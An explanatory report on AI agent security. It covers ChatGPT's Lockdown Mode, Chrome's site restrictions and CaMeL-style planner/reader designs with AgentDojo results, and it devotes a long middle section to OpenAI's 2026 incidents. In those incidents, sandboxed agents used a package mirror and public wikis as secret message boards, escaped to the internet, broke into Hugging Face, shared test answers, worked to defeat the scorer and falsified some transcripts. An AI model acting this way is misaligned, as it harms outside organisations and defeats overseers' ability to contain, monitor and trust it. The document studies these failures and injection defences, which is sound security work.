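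Even when ChatGPT reads web pages from a cache, content in its answer, such as an embedded image, can make the user's browser contact an outside server directly. OpenAI therefore needs a separate restriction on images.

### What OpenAI does and does not promise

OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that software turns a feature off regardless of what the model tries to do. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves because they don't depend on another AI system that an attacker could mislead. He also considers outward communication by far the easiest of his three conditions to restrict without making an assistant much less useful.

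OpenAI claims that Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft through prompt injection, but does not guarantee that it prevents all theft. Even when a feature is reliably off, data can still escape by another route. OpenAI warns of remaining risk from apps that users have enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques. The restrictions apply to outbound requests, the last stage of an attack.

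The earlier stages can still succeed. A cached page or an uploaded file may contain planted instructions, and ChatGPT may follow them. If a supplier's brochure contains hidden text telling the model to report that a product passed a safety test, the user may get a false answer even though no data has left. Lockdown Mode protects confidentiality but does little for integrity. Even without an attack, a cached page can be out of date, so ChatGPT may give a wrong answer about a regulation that changed after OpenAI saved its copy.

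Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use information from past conversations. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat. This creates a possible return path, since ChatGPT could remember a private detail from a protected chat and use it later in one with live browsing. Someone who relies on the mode for sensitive work would need to manage memory separately.

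Willison infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's description of the threat has changed. In June 2026, The Decoder quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". OpenAI's help page now describes it as a known security risk when an AI system processes untrusted content.

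### Apps that administrators allow

Apps connect ChatGPT to outside services such as email, calendars and file stores. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to these services and actions that change something in them when either would conflict with its protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported in June that apps could still use data already copied to OpenAI. Lockdown Mode also turns off ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents.

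Larger organisations get more freedom, because OpenAI accepts that some of their critical work depends on apps. Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app there. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, remain available. OpenAI gives them the following guidance:

| Risk | App or action |
|---|---|
| High, not recommended | Reading or writing through an app the organisation does not trust |
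| High, not recommended | Writing through a trusted app when outsiders might see the result |
| Medium, use with caution | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result |
| Medium, use with caution | Reading through a trusted app |
| Medium, use with caution | Searching an indexed copy of the organisation's data |

The guidance has no low-risk category. It advises against even reading through an untrusted app, which makes sense because the query itself gives information to whoever runs the app. Reading through a trusted app can still bring in private data that then leaves by another route.

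For example, an administrator might let ChatGPT read staff email and post to a project board that outside contractors can see. A stranger's email could then instruct ChatGPT to copy a private message to the board. Each permission might look reasonable on its own, but together they restore all three of Willison's conditions. Administrators therefore have to consider the permissions together and know who can see the result of every action they allow.

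### Flaws that Check Point found

The security company Check Point has twice found a way for data to leave ChatGPT that OpenAI had not blocked. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that the first could expose messages and uploaded files. OpenAI fixed it on 20 February, and there was no evidence that attackers had used it.

The second flaw affected Lockdown Mode directly. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point had bypassed the mode through ChatGPT's previews of web pages. OpenAI ran these previews in a sandbox meant to keep them from contacting outside servers without the user's approval, but the sandbox did not fully contain them. According to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September and Check Point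 confirmed that its method no longer worked. The version of the attack that needed no click affected ChatGPT Classic, an older desktop app that OpenAI plans to close on 30 January 2027.

The data left through a part of the application other than cached browsing, so turning off the listed features was not enough. Lockdown Mode's trusted base includes the software that displays ChatGPT's answers on the user's device as well as the servers that run the model. Check Point's retest is good evidence that OpenAI closed this route, but it cannot rule out others. Unlike a data diode, an application as large as ChatGPT has many components that can reach a network.

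### Chrome's read-only and read-writable sites

A cache is no use to an agent that has to place an order or fill in a form. For its Chrome browser, Google designed a system that keeps live browsing but limits which sites an agent can use for each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, divides these sites into two sets. The agent may take in content from read-only sites. On read-writable sites, it may also click and type. (Chrome applies the rule to "origins", the units browsers use to keep websites apart.)

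If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site would be read-only and the supermarket's site read-writable, so information could pass from the recipe to the shopping cart. If the recipe page contained hidden instructions to open the user's webmail, Chrome should block the attempt, because webmail has nothing to do with the task. Chrome can also withhold from the model any parts of a page that come from unrelated sites, such as embedded advertisements.

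Software that Google calls a gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task. When the agent proposes a new site, a separate AI model checks it against the task before Chrome opens it. Google keeps untrusted web content away from the gating function to make it harder to manipulate. The separate model could still misjudge what a task requires. Lockdown Mode avoids this risk by turning off live browsing for every task.

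"Read-only" in this design means the agent cannot click or type on the site. The site still receives a request whenever the agent opens one of its pages. To limit what these requests can carry, Chrome allows an address written by the model only if it is a known public address. This is much like OpenAI's link check and leaves the same leak.

Data can leak more easily through read-writable sites, because the design allows data from any site the agent can read to pass to any site where it can write. If the supermarket publishes customer reviews, a misled agent could put private information in one. Chrome's agent tries to get the user's permission before consequential actions such as sending a message or making a purchase, so the user may be the last safeguard against such a leak.

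Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome initially tracked only the read-writable set, because the team wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. Chrome did not yet keep a separate list of sites that the agent could read but not write to.

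## OpenAI's 2026 incidents with read channels that agents could write to

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing posted messages through two channels meant for reading. (An agent is a language model that works through a task using tools such as a browser or a command line.) One channel was an internal server from which agents could install software, and the other was web access limited to opening pages. OpenAI intended these agents to be pull-only components, which could fetch what they needed but not send anything to each other or to outsiders.

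### The package mirror

Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of software downloaded from public sites called registries. An agent doing programming work needs packages too, but letting it contact the registries directly gives it some access to the internet. OpenAI instead ran a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from the registries and passes them to the agents. The mirror used Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog.

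OpenAI described the arrangement in a technical report in August 2026. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment created for one run, and OpenAI controlled the sandbox's network connections separately. The mirror let agents install packages with less direct exposure to the outside and made installation more reliable. For some tasks OpenAI added a second service, WebCache, which gave agents internet content under central controls.

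OpenAI expected this design to let packages in while preventing agents from sending data out to the internet or communicating with agents in other sandboxes. Isolating agents from each other matters in a test because each agent's score should reflect its own work. Network controls enforced part of these restrictions by blocking destinations other than the mirror, but the mirror's own software had to limit what a request could do once it arrived.

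The MITRE report of 1977 required a reference monitor to be provably correct. That requirement is hardly realistic for a package server that is a large commercial product with user accounts, access tokens and support for plug-ins.

### A message board that needed no break-in

As far as OpenAI knows, agents first wrote a file to the mirror on 20 April. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not reach. The agent searched at length for a workaround, tried and failed to get internet access through the mirror, and left a file there as a by-product. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file wrote a note to the mirror asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own.

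None of this required a vulnerability, because the shared credential that OpenAI had given the agents for installing packages also let them write files. In its list of events, OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential, which describes its intended use and not what it permitted. The failed assumption was that a service for fetching packages would accept only fetches.

OpenAI was also relying on the mirror to withstand hostile requests. Unlike a data diode, which processes nothing from the side it contains, a package mirror has to interpret every request an agent sends. It also needs its own outside connection to fetch packages, so anyone who can control what it fetches can use that connection. By 26 May, agents had used information from the message board to help find a flaw that let them do this.

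Removing write access would not have isolated the agents from each other either. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see signs of other agents installing packages before any of them deliberately sent a message. (METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) The mirror therefore fails the noninterference test even if every agent only reads, because removing one agent's installations from the history changes the cache that another agent sees. If a shared cache reveals whether anyone has requested each of a thousand packages, it can hold up to a thousand bits.

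On 26 May, agents sent write requests through WebCache to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and created a repository there using login tokens that other people had accidentally made public. The incident shows that WebCache, unlike the cached browsing in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, could pass live requests to outside sites, including write requests. OpenAI has no evidence that the incident was connected with the July attack.

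### From the message board to Hugging Face

The table sets the agents' activity beside OpenAI's response, using the dates in OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message on the mirror | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some disallowed internet access |
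| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the mirror | Responders followed an alert to the message board, but let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Used the mirror so heavily that it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the mirror and withdrew the shared credential |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face | No response reported |
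| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Responders followed a new alert, stopped the evaluation and linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

In the July attack, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt mirror to reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure using exposed credentials and weaknesses in its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

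### The warnings that OpenAI missed

The internal team saw the board in late May, about six weeks before the attack began. OpenAI got a clearer warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They saw that the agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

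On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the mirror. They took it offline and, over two days, removed the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or how significant it was. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

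This repair dealt with the known flaws in one product, but agents still shared a complex server that could reach the internet. The rebuilt mirror came online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents reached the internet through it again, and within another 16 hours they had a new message board. METR found that agents could post on the main July board with only the permissions needed to install packages, so withdrawing the old credential could not have stopped them from posting.

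OpenAI executives acknowledged at the Black Hat security conference in August that the attempt to stop the messages had not entirely succeeded (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Training had made the problem harder to fix. The internal research model behind most of the attack was trained while the first board was open and agents could reach the internet through the mirror. OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning from one of its training runs. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and believes this habit carried over to unofficial channels. If a model trained while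 a return path was open, closing that path may not be enough, because the model may have learned to look for another.

The evaluation gave agents a reason to probe their sandboxes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

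### METR's independent findings

METR and Redwood had access to over 70,000 messages and files from the main July board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, sending about 58 messages or files each on average, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents found the main board and exchanged over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message there.

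The agents divided up work, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. METR concluded that they reached some milestones that none of them could have reached alone. This makes the common sandbox test of whether a single agent can get out less informative. If agents can pool what they learn, the test should cover what they can do together.

OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas METR found that they seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Much of their effort went into defeating this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

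METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a concern for any system where investigators use an agent's transcript to check whether the agent followed the rules.

The investigation had considerable limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, though METR says these agents are often unreliable. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include the first message board, from May, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The account of what happened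 before July, including the missed warnings, therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### Whether the agents needed a mirror at all

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack in July that giving sandboxed agents access to the mirror was "entirely unnecessary". He proposed that agents request packages from a human operator or another agent outside the sandbox, and that the recipient of the request put the package in a read-only location. He also said that high-security tests normally place the sandbox behind a hardware data diode, which would have prevented anything from being sent out.

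OpenAI did not answer The Stack's questions about its sandboxes. In its technical report a month later, it defended the controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Some tasks, it said, needed packages or browsing.

Keirstead's read-only location would have blocked both of the mirror's main failures. Agents could not have left messages in it, and it would have had no internet connection for them to use. But human operators could not realistically review individual requests from tens of thousands of agents. If another AI agent handled the requests, it would have to read text from the contained side, which might mislead it much as a malicious email misleads an assistant.

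Copying a fixed set of packages into each sandbox before the run avoids requests altogether. The drawback, as with copying a database across a diode, is that someone has to predict what the agents will need. That seems manageable for an evaluation with a fixed list of 898 tasks, but it would be harder for general training, where tasks vary more and a missing package can make a task impossible. The events of May began with agents that lacked something their tasks required, so a badly chosen set could encourage the same probing.

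According to OpenAI's later account, its tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the staff who investigated the first alert decided to let the run continue. This makes Keirstead less convincing when he says that nobody seemed to be monitoring the sandbox, apart from recording the models' output.

The mirror was also the weak point in an otherwise carefully built sandbox. The Stack reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on 1 July explaining why the company ran each agent in a small virtual machine, which is harder to escape than an ordinary container. He warned that models might try to take control of a system in an overzealous attempt to help. But isolating each agent this way gave little protection because OpenAI had connected all the agents to the same server.

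### Web access limited to reading

The agents in the second case had access to the live web because their task was to look things up. Web browsers use GET requests to ask a server for pages and POST requests to submit something for the server to store or act on, such as a completed form. OpenAI allowed its agents to make GET requests and blocked other types of request, with a few exceptions, according to TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*.

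OpenAI intended its agents to be able to read the web but not change anything on it. It enforced this with a proxy that checked the type of each web request the agents made. But whether a GET request changes anything depends on the server that receives it, so the guarantee held only if every website the agents could reach followed the convention that GET requests change nothing.

DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, ran on a variant of wiki software, about 25 years old, that accepted edits through GET requests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, calls OpenAI's assumption that such requests cannot update data "quite naïve". TNW is more sympathetic, describing relying on this assumption as the obvious control and one that works on almost every website. Both can be right, because a rule that holds on almost every website works well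 for a program that visits a few chosen sites, but an agent that can search the whole web needs to find only one exception.

The episode unfolded as follows:

- On 11 May, agents began leaving test edits on the practice pages of public wikis.
- On 24 May, they started posting on DSEWiki.
- On 2 June, a volunteer moderator noticed the posts and cleaned up the site.
- On 16 June, activity surged, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the following week.
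- On 21 June, network addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's logs, and the agents' activity stopped the next day.
- On 1 and 2 July, agents made a last burst of edits on a different topic.
- On 4 September, four outside researchers published their findings, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident a day later.

The researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described the message board in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found the board by working out where a confined agent might be able to leave messages, then searching those places. They documented about 18,000 posts that agents had made under 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

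Much of the traffic was test answers. The agents had to give a statistic for each state or country on a shuffled list, with fifteen minutes for the first round and sixty seconds for later ones. Many agents were working through the same list at different speeds, so those ahead could post answers for those behind. In one case, an agent posted the figure for Nevada, and another agent answered that question instantly when it came up twenty minutes later. The second agent's score then measured its access to the board rather than its research skill.

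Some agents also managed to send POST requests. The proxy allowed these only to a short list of trusted destinations, but its designers assumed that the destination named in a request was the real one. This second failure was in OpenAI's own software, so it would have been a problem even if every website had followed the convention.

TNW reports that the moderator was deleting around 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. He restored the front page nine times, and after the agents left, he spent another five weeks cleaning up.

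### OpenAI's reply and the search for other sites

OpenAI first responded through Reuters, before the researchers published. The company said it could not respond properly to a report it had not seen, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. OpenAI also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, disputed that the activity amounted to hacking, and denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

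On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. It also said that it needed to expand its practices for disclosing misalignment, the industry's term for unintended AI behaviour, and that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting it. *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, noted that OpenAI did not immediately explain what it had known or why it had waited.

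Reuters reported that OpenAI officials learned of the incident weeks before the researchers published. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company knew before the Hugging Face attack, partly because addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki just before the activity stopped. The timing suggests that someone at OpenAI saw the problem and shut the agents down in June, but it does not show whether that person told the staff who ran the package mirror. If those staff had been told, they would have known 17 days before the July board appeared that agents had turned a read channel into a message board.

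The researchers think the wiki agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face, because the wiki agents had permission to use the web, while the others had to escape a sandbox first (Fortune, 2026). TNW concludes that the two groups had the same idea independently, but they may not have been fully independent. Mowshowitz points out that the wiki explains the origin of a naming habit that also appears on the package mirror. OpenAI has not confirmed a connection, but if there was one, the habit could have passed from one group to the other through training.

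Other people soon looked for similar boards. A group of volunteers believed it had traced agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Nobody had independently confirmed much of this, and the volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company.

Stronger evidence came from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes a 5 October report in which the foundation found that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Reads can thus harm a website even when they change no data. Januschewsky adds that Wikimedia discovered the activity itself rather than hearing about it from OpenAI.

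OpenAI has since released its first six reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 17 September 2026).

### How OpenAI redesigned its research sandboxes

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the agents' access to the package mirror, and it later removed Artifactory from the research environment. It initially blocked all outgoing network access from sandboxed workloads (training runs and evaluations) and required them to run inside small virtual machines. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

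OpenAI based its longer-term plan on the observation that blocking an agent's direct internet access achieves little if the agent can reach another service that has it. OpenAI now uses technical controls to bar high-risk or untrusted workloads from direct and indirect internet access. These workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only for tasks that need it. Other research workloads may use the same service, sometimes including live pages, if OpenAI approves it case by case.

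OpenAI now restricts each high-risk workload's network access at two separate layers, the sandbox and the surrounding cluster of machines. It has also added independent firewalls as a backup, along with controls intended to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxed agents can still reach. With these changes, an attacker would have to defeat several independent controls, whereas in July the agents got out through one vulnerable server.

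For high-risk agents, these rules would address the wiki problem if the cache returns only stored copies. Communication between agents is harder to prevent. Agents can exchange messages through any shared cache or server if one agent's requests affect what another sees. Because its network rules mainly restrict ways out of the environment, OpenAI also plans to train agents to be more robust to messages from unverified channels, and to treat unauthorised coordination as a reason to escalate an incident.

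In the other large change, OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the staff on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but no outsider has tested that estimate. The rule on pausing may prove more important than the monitor, because on 27 June the responders had already found the message board and let the evaluation continue.

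OpenAI is also using its own models to search for weaknesses in its research environment and building tools to shut evaluations down quickly. Many of these measures were still in progress when it published the plan in August. Mowshowitz reports in *What Also Happened* that OpenAI's most advanced model escaped a sandbox again on 20 September, and that OpenAI paused it. He considers the company's recent responses much faster than before but criticises its slow disclosure of incidents. By then, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls or disrupted their websites and services.

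## CaMeL and the planner that never reads untrusted text

Lockdown Mode and OpenAI's redesigned sandboxes limit where an agent can send data, but they do little to protect integrity, because the same model still reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. Several research designs split these jobs between a reader and a planner. The planner sends work to the reader but never receives the text the reader handles.

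### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023) proposed such a split in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, using two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools such as email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program between them, called the controller, stores each piece of untrusted text under a name and shows the privileged model only the name.

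Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then directs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything.

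The quarantined model is an answer-only component, and the controller enforces the one-way rule. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. This return path has a known capacity; for example, a choice among eight categories carries at most three bits.

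In *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, Brauchler describes similar designs from his work at the security firm NCC Group and extends the exception to other "safe" types of data, such as whole numbers. In his example, a model reads a product description and passes on only the quantity to buy. Ordinary code has to check that the value is a number, because a model doing the check could be misled. The number can't contain an instruction, but it could still be wrong, so Brauchler would also ask the user to confirm the purchase.

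Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The user also reads the quarantined model's output, which an attacker could use to try to persuade them to copy private data to the attacker's website.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", builds on the dual-LLM pattern. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

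1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It keeps the results in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer it wants, such as an email address.
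4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value. These are labels that record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values the program derived from which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy, which uses these labels to decide whether the call may go ahead.

CaMeL's privileged model writes the program before any tool returns data, so it needs a description of the data's format in advance. Without one, it can't write the code that extracts the date from a search result, for example. An ordinary agent can look at the result and work out which part is the date.

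The split can also help confidentiality. Extracting an address from an email is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model on the user's computer could do it. The company that runs the privileged model would then see the request but not the emails.

### Sending Bob a document

In the CaMeL paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can write a program to do this without seeing the notes.

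Now suppose an outsider who can edit the notes adds an instruction for any AI system that reads them to give the outsider's address as Bob's.

| Step in the program | Honest notes | Notes with the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the meeting notes | The interpreter stores the notes with a label recording their source | The same |
| Ask the quarantined model for the document's name | "Budget draft" | "Budget draft" |
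| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's email address | Bob's address | The outsider's address |
| Fetch the document | The budget draft, with a label recording who may read it | The same |
| Send the document to the address | Bob may read the draft, so the policy allows the email | The outsider may not read the draft, so the policy stops the email |

If the planted sentence had told the assistant to forward the whole inbox, the attack would have failed even without a policy, because the program has no step that forwards the inbox and the quarantined model can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

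The false address gets much further because it leaves the plan unchanged. It is a valid email address, so it has the right type, and the program calls the same tools in the same order. Under the dual-LLM pattern alone, the document would go to the outsider. DeepMind identified this flaw in Willison's design, and CaMeL's policies are meant to fix it.

A policy can reject only values that break a rule. If the planted sentence replaced the document's name with the name of another file Bob is allowed to read, every check would pass and Bob would get the wrong file. CaMeL's labels show that the name came from the meeting notes, but not whether it is correct.

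### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, messaging, banking and travel booking. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, gave it 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. They paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives

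40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security tests.

Later tests with 949 cases use 14 attacker goals instead of 6 for office work.

In each security test, the attacker's text appears in something the agent reads while doing the task. Ordinary code then checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might mislead the judge too.

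Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL with an undefended agent, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Measure | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed when there was no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed during attacks | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0.0% |

They ran the undefended agent themselves but used the results reported by CaMeL's developers, because they couldn't fully reproduce them. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there was no attack, but slightly more under attack, when the undefended agent often failed at its original task.

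The CaMeL paper reports that the system used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's longer run time to long programs, retries after errors, and extra calls to the quarantined model.

### Results with other models and stronger attacks

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, by an amount that varies widely between tests. When *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code to its own set-up, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, though none of 629 attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* presents a rival defence, which completed 59 tasks and let 4 attacks through.

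Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, and found that giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies because they considered any particular choice of policies arbitrary, so these figures exclude any loss from policies.

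The zeros for successful attacks are less informative than they look, because AgentDojo's attacks are now weak. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a multi-agent version of the benchmark with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, since adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model in a large study. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got a zero by having a language model remove suspicious text from tool results, and GPT-4o completed 74.1% of tasks with this filter. But the filter has to recognise each attack, whereas CaMeL's control-flow integrity holds even if every attack fools the quarantined model.

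AgentDojo's standard attack tells the agent to carry out an extra task before the user's. A fixed plan blocks this kind of attack, so the test reveals little about false values within a plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, and 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its task completion fell sharply. Quoting CaMeL's security with the checks on and its usefulness with them off therefore combines results from two different systems.

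*The LLMbda Calculus* also discusses two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, a document directed a payment, which CaMeL's designers regard as outside the threats it covers. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text-matching test counted the quotation as a successful attack. Three other defences, including FIDES, also failed to block similar cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats this as a limit of all information-flow controls, because they don't judge whether a permitted statement is harmful.

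### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works well when the user's request determines the steps, but badly when the agent has to learn them from something it reads, such as a software installation guide or a manager's email with a list of jobs.

A CaMeL program can contain branches that depend on untrusted data. For example, it can pay an invoice if the amount is under $100 and otherwise ask the user. Anyone who writes the invoice can't add a third branch but can choose between these two, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. They don't count it as a breach of control-flow integrity because both branches were in the plan from the start.

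The guarantee therefore depends on how narrow the plan is. AgentDojo includes a task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports two trials without policy checks in which the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. An attacker who controlled the file could decide what the agent did, even though the agent kept to its plan. The assumption that a program written from trusted text would restrict the agent to what the user had in mind failed here.

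Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen face a similar difficulty, because almost every action depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and adds checks that compare different views of the same page. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice got past some of these checks. The adapted design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, or 6.57 times as many with its strongest checks.

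### Policies, approvals and side channels

People have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, which its designers list among its main limitations. Each policy is a Python function that allows or denies a single tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises this because the function considers only the current call, its arguments and their origins. That works for a rule about who may receive a file, but a rule that the agent must make a backup before deleting anything is harder to express because it concerns the order of several calls.

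When a policy can't settle a case, CaMeL can ask the user. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that people who get many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. Willison notes that experts make such mistakes too, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Willison is also uneasy about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, which he finds hard himself, even after two decades of work on application security.

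Side channels are a further limit, because the pattern of an agent's tool calls can reveal private data even if no call contains it. Denning's implicit flow is one example. If a program opens a public legal website only when a confidential contract contains a penalty clause, a policy that checks only where the address came from would allow the request, because the address was already in the program. To catch the leak, the interpreter would have to treat the condition that led to a call as one of the call's inputs, which would also make the policy reject more calls that are harmless. A program that makes one request for each name in a private list would also reveal the list's length.

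### f-secure and planning one step at a time

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an earlier design called f-secure (for "flow-secure"). Its planner is a language model that plans one step at a time instead of writing a program in advance. A rule-based executor carries out each step, calling a separate language model when needed. A security monitor controls which results reach the planner.

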